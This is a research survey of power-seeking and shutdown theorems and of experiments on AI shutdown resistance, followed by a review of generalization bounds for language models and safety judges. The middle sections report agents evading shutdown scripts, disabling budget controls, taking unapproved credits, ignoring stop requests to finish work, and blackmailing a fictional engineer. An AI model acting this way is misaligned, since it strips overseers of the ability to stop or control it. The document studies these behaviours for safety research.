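$V^*_R$ is the total reward of the best policy for $R$, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as a reward now and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change the state it is already in, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

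Suppose an agent can shut down for good, or stay on and spend the rest of its time either planning routes or writing reports. The reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. Once it has shut down, the agent has only one possible future, with an average reward of 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that is still choosing between routes and reports can take whichever has the higher reward. The larger of the two numbers averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3. With nine jobs to choose from, its power would be 9/10.

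A state's measured power depends on which reward functions go into the average. If all of them rewarded only shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues address this by considering every way to rearrange a reward function's values among the states.

### Counting rearrangements

Take rewards of 10, 5 and 0 and assign them to the three outcomes in every possible order:

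| Shutdown | Routes | Reports | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Routes |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Routes |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Reports |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Reports |

Shutdown is best in two of the six orderings. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) makes the same count for Pac-Man, where the player can die to a ghost immediately or survive to reach a cherry or an apple.

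The general proof works by swapping rewards. In any ordering where shutdown is best, swapping its reward with that of planning routes makes planning routes best, and swapping it with that of writing reports makes writing reports best. Different starting orderings never lead to the same result, so at least twice as many orderings favour staying on as favour shutdown. With $n$ alternatives to shutdown there are $n$ such swaps, so shutdown is best in at most one out of $n + 1$ orderings.

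In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved only that staying on is optimal at least as often as shutting down. They asked whether having more swaps would guarantee a larger majority, and Turner and Tadepalli proved a year later that it does.

One state offers more options than another if its possible futures contain a relabelled copy of the other's. Turner and colleagues proved that, at any discount rate, the action that leads to more options is optimal for at least half of the reward rearrangements for which the two actions differ. But exact copies are rare in realistic environments. Turner and colleagues' result for an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward ($\gamma = 1$) applies more widely, because it is enough to count the states in which the agent could remain forever. Shutdown is one such state, and an agent that enters it can't reach any of the others, of which Pac-Man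 has thousands.

An agent with $\gamma = 0$ considers only the next state's reward, so options after that state have no value to it. Later options also have no value when an episode ends after one response, as in InstructGPT's training, but they do when an episode covers a long agent task.

The proofs cover shutdown and the loss of options. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would also accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and said that nobody yet formally understood when a power-seeking policy disempowers other agents. They also acknowledged that their count weights every rearrangement of rewards equally, whereas designers try to choose good rewards.

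### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Real agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli looked for the weakest condition that would support the swapping argument, and found that the agent only has to be *retargetable*. A decision procedure takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. It is $n$-retargetable from shutdown to staying on if, for every parameter that makes it shut down, $n$ different rearrangements make it stay on, with no overlap between the results. The $n$-to-1 majority then follows however well or badly the procedure maximises reward. A procedure that shuts down whatever the reward is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

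Because the result is so general, applying it to a particular training method requires showing that the method is retargetable, and the conclusion depends on what the method's parameter rearranges. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game whose first screen offers five actions. In their example, two retargetable procedures lead to opposite predictions about survival. Suppose the player dies unless it climbs down a ladder. If a procedure picks the action with the highest immediate reward, climbing down is best in only a fifth of the rearrangements, so the player dies in most of them. If a procedure instead picks the best final outcome, the player survives in most rearrangements, because more outcomes are available to a living player.

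Turner and Tadepalli also argued that better algorithms are more retargetable. DQN, an early deep RL algorithm, never learned to leave the game's first room, so rearranging the rewards could not have sent it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, could discover and return to distant rooms, so changing the rewards could redirect it. They speculated that agents would therefore become more inclined to seek power as training methods improved. Their analysis of the game was only partly formal, and they did not see how to apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states, which are much closer than a small grid to the environment of an agent using a computer.

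Another difficulty is that a pretrained model starts with tendencies that further training may not overcome. Suppose a language model responds to a shutdown request by shutting down 99.9% of the time, and chooses routes or reports 0.05% of the time each. A developer assigns rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 to the three outcomes and trains the model with a KL penalty. The formula behind DPO gives the optimal policy. With $\beta = 0.5$, training can raise the odds of one outcome relative to another by a factor of at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the model still shuts down at least 99% of the time under all six ways of assigning the rewards. Such a model is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it. With $\beta = 0.05$, the maximum factor is about 485 million, and the model stays on more than 90% of the time under four of the six assignments.

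The condition therefore failed when strong penalties kept models close to their starting policies, and it became more plausible again as developers weakened or removed those penalties. But it still requires developers to reward or penalise responses to shutdown.

### When the reward is not the goal

The 2021 paper represents a highly intelligent agent as an optimal policy for its reward function, so rearranging the rewards in its model means rearranging the agent's goals. Turner criticised this way of thinking in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward is a signal that changes a network during training, and that the network need not end up trying to obtain it. A footnote in Turner and Tadepalli's paper repeats the point and concedes that they use "reward function" loosely to describe an agent's goals. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial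 Intelligence* (2022), accordingly predicts only that policies tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimise the reward function they were trained on.

In the coding example, when a program passes the tests, training makes its tokens more probable. The model doesn't need to represent the reward of 1 for this to happen. It could learn to write good programs, to satisfy whoever reads them, or to get past tests, and all three would have earned the same rewards.

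The criticism affects the count directly. If training never includes a shutdown request, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another outcome that never occurs in training changes none of the updates, so both versions produce the same model. Turner and Tadepalli make the same point about rooms that a weak algorithm never reaches. A theorem about trained agents therefore needs some account of the goals that training produces.

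### Trained agents in new situations

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. They call a goal *training-compatible* if the agent's behaviour during training was optimal for it.

Their example is CoinRun, a game where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both training-compatible goals. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

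Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or continue but can't return to any state it saw in training. Rewards in the new states don't affect whether a goal fits the training data, so rearranging them always produces another goal that fits, and the swapping argument applies again.

In the model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. Let $V$ be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to one such state. If shutdown is optimal, its reward must be at least $V$ times that state's reward. When $V$ is greater than 1, swapping the two rewards therefore makes shutdown worse than repeatedly visiting that state. If $n$ reachable states have $V$ greater than 1, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals. That is at least 90% with 9 such states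 and at least 99% with 99.

The discount rate determines how many states count. Suppose the agent can stay in a state forever once it arrives. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the state counts if the agent can reach it within 22 steps. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it counts only if the agent can reach it in one step.

The theorem is closer to the real worry than earlier ones because it concerns a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation, but it needs more assumptions. The agent must have a goal that works like a reward function, its environment must be finite, and it must care enough about the future. Rewards can't be negative, since an agent that kept returning to a bad state would then have a reason to shut down. The most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal at random from those that fit the training data. Results from CoinRun suggest otherwise, because the agent learned the simple goal of running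 to the end even though many other goals, including absurd ones, also fit the data.

### A theorem without counting

Elliott Thornley reached a similar conclusion in 2024 without assuming that goals are chosen at random. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out the argument. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it. Suppose the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares only about results, so it doesn't mind tampering with the button. Thornley proved that such an agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what will happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button if it prefers what will happen with it pressed.

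This suggests building agents that have no preference between longer and shorter lives. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small agents in grid worlds to choose at random between the available episode lengths and collect as many coins as they could in the length chosen. This is a clear case of a shutdown theorem leading to a training method, though not at the scale of a commercial model. Thorstad objects that such agents give up too much, because even when pressing a button would lengthen the episode and give access to far more coins, they press it only some of the time.

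Thorstad's other objection is that the theorem describes an agent that has received no request to shut down. A request is evidence that a person has seen some danger, and it can change which outcome the agent prefers, as in the off-switch game. An agent that respects people's wishes also won't be indifferent between honouring a request and defying it, so it doesn't meet Thornley's condition about tampering.

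### Thorstad's case against the counting argument

In a second paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticises the use of Turner and colleagues' theorem in arguments that AI could permanently disempower humanity. Those arguments require that many agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The theorem supports only the much weaker claim that an agent usually does better by keeping its options open. Money is useful for most human goals, but few people would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things. An agent with more power in Turner and colleagues' sense is better placed to achieve its goals, which could include helping people.

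Thorstad also argues that the count depends on how a modeller describes shutdown. A modeller could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has three states in the example above, there are five possible outcomes, and a Dreamland state is best in 72 of the 120 orderings, or 60%. With 198 Dreamland states, one of them is best in 99% of orderings.

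If counting states is a good way to predict behaviour, developers can solve the shutdown problem by building a Dreamland. But if counting fails there because any sensible agent would see that the dream states are all much alike, then it was never a good way to predict what an agent will do about shutdown.

The most damaging objection is that we can learn little about a particular agent from rearrangements of its values, because it acts on the values it has. Thorstad gives the example of a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean the person came close to being one. Adding more possible crimes increases the number of bad rearrangements without making the person more dangerous.

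The six orderings show the same problem. Four of them favour staying on, but if a developer's training process produces one of the two shutdown-first orderings 95% of the time, the agent will shut down 95% of the time. Turning the count into a probability requires knowing how likely training is to produce each ordering, which the theorem doesn't provide.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad makes the corresponding objection to Krakovna and Kramar. If every goal compatible with training were equally likely, a model that had learned not to steal garden snakes would have no tendency to leave an unattended albino snake alone. Language models generalise much better because they learn what theft is. The objection is stronger for pretrained models than for the untrained networks for which theorists developed this approach, since pretraining makes some goals far more likely than others.

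Some of Thorstad's evidence that language models would behave well is weak. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused. But a model can give the right answer in conversation and still act badly as an agent, as Anthropic's models did when they blackmailed a fictional engineer. Pretraining makes it implausible that a model's goals are drawn at random, but it doesn't guarantee that those goals are good.

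### What remains without the count

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends instrumental convergence with an argument that relies less on counting states. Tarsney was answering Thorstad's earlier work, but the argument is also a reply to Dreamland.

Tarsney describes a situation by the set of lotteries it makes available, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. One situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. An agent that maximises expected utility does at least as well with the larger set whatever its goals, and with some goals it does better. So an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set.

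A stronger version applies when the new situation extends the agent's options in every direction. Suppose an agent faces three outcomes with a chance of one third each, and an alternative would let it move ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes will take the alternative, even at some risk. If an agent expects a utility of 0.9 with the extra power, 0.6 without it and 0 if the attempt fails, it should try for the power whenever the chance of failure is below one third.

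Survival fits this scheme if an agent that stays on could do nothing, and so produce whatever would have happened without it. The same reasoning applies to Dreamland, because an agent that stays on can also count sheep. Its options therefore include everything Dreamland offers, however many states are used to represent Dreamland. This answers Thorstad's objection that the case for avoiding shutdown depends on how many states represent shutdown.

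This reply has a drawback, however. For an agent that cares about doing as people ask, refusing a shutdown request and then sitting idle is a different outcome from complying, so its options after refusing no longer include everything it could have had by shutting down. Tarsney also admits that real choices almost always close off some possibilities while opening others, so one set of lotteries will rarely contain another.

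Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose again that there are three outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/2. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each. An agent that likes only two of the outcomes gets an expected utility of 1 in the first situation and 4/5 in the second. An agent that likes only one gets 1/2 in the first and 3/5 in the second. Which situation gives the agent more power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes it likes.

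This problem shrinks as the available power grows. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would do well whatever its goals. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and may predict little about agents in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and takes many resources.

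In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random and finds partial support for the thesis. Such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more choices later. So the value of keeping options open doesn't depend on Turner and colleagues' model. But Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, and thinks the results support predictions of catastrophe weakly at best. As Thorstad notes, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

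Neither of them answers Thorstad's point about particular agents. Tarsney is right that even a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be alarming, but explicitly offers no argument that real agents' goals are anything like random. Their work makes a good case that power is useful to many possible agents, but experiments are needed to find out whether the agents that developers actually train will pursue it.

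### Shortcuts when the honest route is blocked

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten language models on seven office tasks in a terminal. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a machine-learning run is about to hit a spending limit. The agent can save the run's progress and ask for an extension, or disable the control that will end the run. In another, the agent can cover a cloud budget shortfall by taking another team's credits without approval.

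Each of the ten models attempted each of the seven tasks three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, and the other eight models had a combined rate of about 2%. Three of the tasks accounted for 85% of the cases.

Blocking the official route, so that only a forbidden shortcut could complete the task, had the largest effect. It raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the matched baseline. With 210 runs per condition, that is about 33 extra cases, more than a third of all cases. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

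The increase suggests that some agents break rules because doing so is useful, as instrumental convergence predicts. But the shortcut was useful for finishing the assigned task, so an agent could take it out of persistence, without any wider interest in power. Some shortcuts, such as leaving hidden notes for a later session, are also only loosely related to the resource acquisition and shutdown resistance Bostrom had in mind. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say their labels describe actions, not causes.

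### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

Earlier studies found much higher rates of shutdown avoidance. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad reviews the most comprehensive of them, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). In that study, thirteen models worked through a series of mathematics problems, fetching each one with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and carried on with the problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

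The models had instructions to solve the problems and no instruction to accept shutdown, so they may have been obeying rather than resisting. Schlatter and colleagues therefore added an instruction to comply. The rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they made clear that the model should allow the shutdown even if that left the task unfinished, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

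Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found in 2025 that even the strengthened instructions were unclear, because they didn't tell the model how to let the shutdown happen, which was to keep calling the command for the next problem. When they explained this to three leading models, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was to replace them with a more capable system.

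That second result is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation, since an agent has more reason to resist permanent replacement than a brief interruption. Ambiguous instructions look like the better explanation for most of the resistance in this experiment. The behaviour could still cause harm, because operators in a hurry will also give unclear instructions.

### Sixty-three thousand shutdown requests

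*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) addresses another ambiguity, whether a shutdown request is genuine. An agent that reads files and web pages may encounter instructions planted by an attacker, which it should ignore. *ShutdownMod* therefore gives agents a tool for checking a request's signature.

Researchers inserted a shutdown request into recorded sessions of agents at work and logged the next response. The sessions came from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a set of real conversations with developers. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or sessions, with six versions of the request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests. The agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.

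A smaller set of runs had no signature tool. There the rate of non-compliance was higher in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. The table gives the rates for Terminal-Bench 2, along with the results of a further test in which the researchers hid a false shutdown request in the data that the agent was reading:

| Model | Non-compliance with signature tool | Non-compliance without it | Stopped for a false request |
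|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored 23% of unsigned requests to stop but none of those it could verify, and it stopped for only one of the false ones. This looks more like caution about unverified senders than a tendency to avoid shutdown. Gemini 3.1 Pro was easy to stop, even for an attacker.

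The tool may not fully explain the lower rates. The runs that included it also gave agents an explicit list of responses, including terminating, which made it clearer how to stop. In the runs without the tool, 77% of the non-compliant agents kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's finding suggests that some of them would have stopped with better instructions.

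On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had verified from the signature that the request was genuine. Many agents wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its token budget as a deadline: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The measure also counts some cases that are hardly resistance. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses with a recorded reason, the agent agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

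Non-compliance was lowest in all three settings when the request cancelled the task. An agent that keeps running to finish its work has no reason to continue once nobody wants the work, so this result fits a motive tied to the task better than a general wish to survive. The evidence is indirect, because a cancellation notice may be easier to understand than the other requests.

### Whether the tests bear on the theorems

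The theorems concern the share of possible goals that favour avoiding shutdown, while the experiments measure how often a few models, each produced by one training process, avoid it. A low rate doesn't contradict the theorems, since developers may have trained these models to have one of the minority of goals that don't favour avoiding shutdown. A high rate wouldn't confirm the theorems either, since confusion, persistence or imitation of human text could produce the same behaviour.

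The results do count against applying the theorems to language models by treating the prompt as the model's whole goal. A user can give an agent a new goal by changing its prompt, so the 150 tasks in ShutdownMod resemble 150 different goals. If the models cared only about completing their task, they would have had a reason to ignore almost every request except a cancellation. Instead they complied at least 96% of the time in each setting. The prompt directs what these models work on, but it doesn't replace their other dispositions, including a strong tendency to stop when told to.

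To test the theorems themselves, researchers would have to vary training. They could give copies of one starting model the same tasks, rearrange the rewards for shutdown and its alternatives across the copies, and count how many copies avoid shutdown. This would show whether the training method is retargetable. Varying the strength of the KL penalty would show how much of the starting model's behavior persists when the rewards change. To test Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, researchers could train copies with different random seeds, leave shutdown out of training, and see whether the copies respond to their first shutdown request in many different ways or nearly all in the same way.

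## Generalization bounds

Generalization is how a model's behaviour on training data carries over to new data, such as its first shutdown request. Learning theory has mostly studied the narrower case in which the new data come from the same source as the training data. A *generalization bound* is a proved upper limit on how much worse the model can do on the new data than on the training data. This difference is called the gap.

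### The simplest bound

Suppose a model's loss on each example is between 0 and 1, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Its training error is its average loss on $N$ training examples, and its true error is its average loss over all the examples the same source could produce.

If someone picked the model before seeing the data, its training error is probably close to its true error. For $N$ independent examples, the true error exceeds the training error by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$, by Hoeffding's inequality. With 1,000 examples, the probability of a gap of 0.05 or more is below 1%.

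But training picks the model after seeing the data, and among enough candidates some will do well on the training examples by luck. The solution is to limit the gap for every candidate at once. Write each model $h$ as a string of $L(h)$ bits, in a code where no string is the start of another. Let $\delta$ be the total chance of failure that a developer will accept, and give each model a share $2^{-L(h)}$ of it. In such a code the shares add up to at most 1. Setting Hoeffding's limit equal to the model's share, $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2} = \delta\, 2^{-L(h)}$, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

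$$\text{true error} - \text{training error} \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this bound holds for every model the code can describe, including the trained one, whatever method produced it. $L(h)\ln 2$ is the model's description length in nats.

A billion parameters at 16 bits each take 16 billion bits, or about 11 billion nats. With 50,000 examples, the size of the training set in the image benchmark CIFAR-10, the formula gives an upper bound of 333 on the gap. The loss can't exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous.

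With 20 billion tokens, treated for the moment as independent examples, the error rate on new tokens can exceed the training error rate by at most 0.53. A model that mispredicts 40% of its training tokens would then mispredict at most 93% of new ones. This bound is weak but no longer vacuous, since guessing at random among 50,000 possible tokens fails 99.998% of the time.

Both calculations use the same theorem, but the results differ because developers moved from small labelled datasets to enormous amounts of text. A change in training can therefore make a theoretical result useful as well as invalidate one. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) relies on an estimate that twenty tokens per parameter is also roughly the best use of a fixed training budget. At that ratio the bound does not get worse as models grow, since 10 billion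 parameters and 200 billion tokens give 0.53 again. Storing each parameter in 4 bits halves the bound to 0.26.

### Random labels and uniform convergence

Classical theory measured the richness of the whole class of models that training could choose from, rather than the trained model itself. The VC dimension, for example, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. If the class is simple enough compared with the number of training examples, no model in it can have a large gap between its error on those examples and its error on new data. This property is called *uniform convergence*.

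In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary image networks can fit random labels. With ten classes, a network that has memorised random labels makes no errors in training and is wrong 90% of the time on new examples, a gap of 0.9. A bound that depends only on the class of networks therefore can't be lower than 0.9, even when the same network is trained on correct labels and the gap may be tiny. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) describes all such bounds as vacuous at practical scale.

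The compression formula handles this experiment better because it depends on the description length of the trained network. A network that fits $N$ random labels from ten classes has to encode those labels, which takes about $N \ln 10$ nats. The formula then gives a bound of $\sqrt{(\ln 10)/2}$, or about 1.07, which is correctly vacuous. A network with the same architecture trained on real labels may have a much shorter description.

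In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter raised a deeper objection, that uniform convergence can fail even when it is applied only to the networks that training finds. They constructed problems where a trained network had a low true error but got every example wrong on another dataset, one just as typical of the source as the training set. Training on that other dataset would have produced a different network, which would fail in the same way on some other dataset. So for any given dataset, some of the networks that training finds have a gap near 1 between their error on that dataset and their true error, even though they all have a low true error.

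The argument also applies to the compression formula, because Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between training and test error equally in both directions. In the argument's examples, the trained network can't have a short description. A theorist can still compress it into a slightly different network and prove a bound for the new network, and most of the later progress has come from this approach.

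### Bounds for language models

Most of that work uses *PAC-Bayes* bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". These apply to a model drawn at random from a distribution $Q$ that training produces. They replace description length with the KL divergence of $Q$ from a prior $P$, which the theorist must fix before seeing the data. If $Q$ always gives the same model $h$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, and with $P(h) = 2^{-L(h)}$ this is the description length $L(h)$ times $\ln 2$. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to compute non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples.

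Language models add two difficulties. Their usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that appeared, has no upper limit, and neighbouring tokens are far from independent.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) limits the otherwise unlimited loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a share of 10%, the mixing caps the loss on any token at 18.9 bits and adds at most 0.15 bits to it. The paper avoids the dependence between tokens by treating each document as one example.

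There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the models' descriptions had to be very short. Lotfi and colleagues trained each model within a small random subspace of its possible weights, so a random seed and a short list of numbers could reconstruct it. This produced the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including some with over 800 million parameters. But Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in the follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, that the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

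The follow-up counts tokens instead of documents. It takes the actual loss on each token and subtracts the loss expected given all the earlier tokens. By definition, this difference averages zero, whatever the earlier tokens were. A running total of these differences is a *martingale*, like the winnings of a gambler who plays only fair games. Even if the gambler bases each bet on past results, the total is unlikely to drift far from zero. Azuma's inequality limits this drift much as Hoeffding's limits a sum of independent terms, so the square-root formula has the same form, with $N$ now the number of tokens.

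On a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, this gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which writes good text. The only compression was storing each weight in two to four bits after training. For 70 billion weights at two bits each and 1.2 trillion tokens, the square-root formula gives 0.20, before multiplying by the range of the loss.

The bound covers only contexts that appear in the dataset. It limits the average loss on newly drawn next tokens for those contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this still tests generalization, because many different tokens could follow most contexts. For a family of GPT-2 models, an estimate of the quantity they bound had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

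Finzi and colleagues, including Kolter, tightened the token-level bound by taking into account how much the loss varies. Their limit on the gap is a sum of four terms:

$$C \log V \;+\; \Sigma\sqrt{C} \;+\; \sqrt{2C} \;+\; \text{quantization gap}$$

$V$ is the vocabulary size and $\Sigma$ measures the variation in the loss. $C$ is roughly the number of parameters per token times the nats needed to store each parameter. The $\sqrt{2C}$ term is the penalty for limiting the worst-case loss, and the quantization gap is the loss added by rounding the weights.

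With 50,000 possible tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, $C$ is about 1/9. The terms are then about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, which add up to about 1.8. If the training loss is 2 nats, the loss on redrawn tokens is at most 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. A loss of 3.8 nats is equivalent to choosing among 45 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2 nats to choosing among 7.

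Finzi and colleagues computed the bound for Pythia, a family of open models, and found that it improved with model size. They excluded the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because rounding its weights had failed. The $C \log V$ term stayed constant, but the larger models' losses varied less and rounding degraded them less.

Finzi and colleagues also estimated description length from the training curve. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models and both train on each token as soon as the sender transmits it. The number of bits needed to send the whole dataset is then the sum of the losses during training, and the receiver ends up with the trained model too. Subtracting the number of bits needed to send the same data with the finished model gives an estimate of the information in the model. For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of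 the parameter count. The resulting bounds were weaker than those from counting rounded weights, but Finzi and colleagues expect them to become stronger than those bounds somewhere above 20 billion parameters. *Requential Coding* (2026) develops a related code, and its bounds also improve as models grow with the dataset fixed at 2 billion tokens.

These results support a modest version of the theory's original aim. Large models do more than memorise their training text, and their compressibility helps prove it. But Finzi and colleagues concede that although a favourable training curve is evidence that a model is simple, it does not explain why.

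### Certificates for reinforcement learning and for judges

Later training stages weaken a generalization bound derived for pretraining. Lotfi and colleagues found looser bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA, because fine-tuning for dialogue had made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. A bound for a later stage must be based on that stage's own loss and data.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) provides a bound for this kind of training. Such a bound is difficult to obtain because the model's responses are random and their distribution changes as the model does. The paper separates the randomness from the model, using the fact that sampling a token is equivalent to adding random noise from a fixed distribution to every possible token's score and picking the token with the highest result. If the noise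 counts as part of the example, the response is a fixed function of the prompt and the noise, so the usual argument for generalization bounds applies. The argument also extends to tasks with several steps, as long as the environment is predictable or its randomness can be separated in the same way. It doesn't cover live tools that change over time.

The bound also needs a very short description of what training changed. Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with ordinary reinforcement learning and no KL penalty. They then trained a student to imitate it by adjusting a very small set of numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The student kept 84% to 97% of the first model's performance. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the student's guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy and 6 to 11 points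 below its own measured accuracy.

For mathematics, the complexity penalty was 7 or 8 points with 456,285 training questions, which by the square-root formula corresponds to an update of about one kilobyte. Standard low-rank updates (LoRA) gave only vacuous bounds, even though they train far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. Published frontier recipes include no step to keep updates as small as a kilobyte, so the theorem covers reinforcement learning in principle but gives no useful bound for those runs.

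The programming bound also limits how far the proxy reward, which is based on unit tests, can fall on new tasks. It has no term for the difference between the proxy and the true reward, so a model that had learned to pass the tests with lookup tables could have an equally good bound.

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) apply the theory directly to safety by certifying judges, which are models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. They fine-tuned five existing judges on four datasets, and standard LoRA gave vacuous bounds every time. Even on BeaverTails, which has about 300,000 examples, the LoRA updates took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits to encode. The square-root formula gives a gap of 0.96 for the shortest update.

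The solution was an update that could be as small as one trainable number per layer. For a judge with 32 layers, these numbers took up 64 bits, but the scaling factors needed to decode them took up another 512. Sharing one factor across all layers cut the total from 576 bits to 80. On BeaverTails, the smaller updates guaranteed error rates of at most 17% to 23%. The judges' measured error rates were 2 to 7 percentage points higher than with LoRA.

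A developer can get a similar guarantee more simply by keeping some labelled examples out of training. Because the model is fixed before it is tested on those examples, the bound doesn't depend on description length. With 10,000 held-out examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, whatever the model's size. Lamb and colleagues reply that labelled safety data can be scarce, and that a held-out test doesn't show which properties of a model help it generalise. Both points are fair, but a laboratory with plenty of data has little practical reason to compute a compression bound.

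### A measure that moved while the error did not

A bound that is too loose to guarantee anything might still help explain generalization. Theorists have proposed many measures of a trained network for this purpose, hoping that networks with lower values would perform better on new data. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, tested whether these measures stay stable when the network's performance does.

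Zhang and Louis's main example is the path norm, which many theorists regard as the strongest measure based on the size of a network's weights. Roughly, it multiplies the sizes of the weights along each path from input to output and sums the products. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing. They kept the data and architecture fixed and changed only the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) or the learning rate (which sets the size of its steps).

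| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm | Trend with more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 | Falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | Near 0.1 | Changes direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 | Falls by a factor of about 10,000 |

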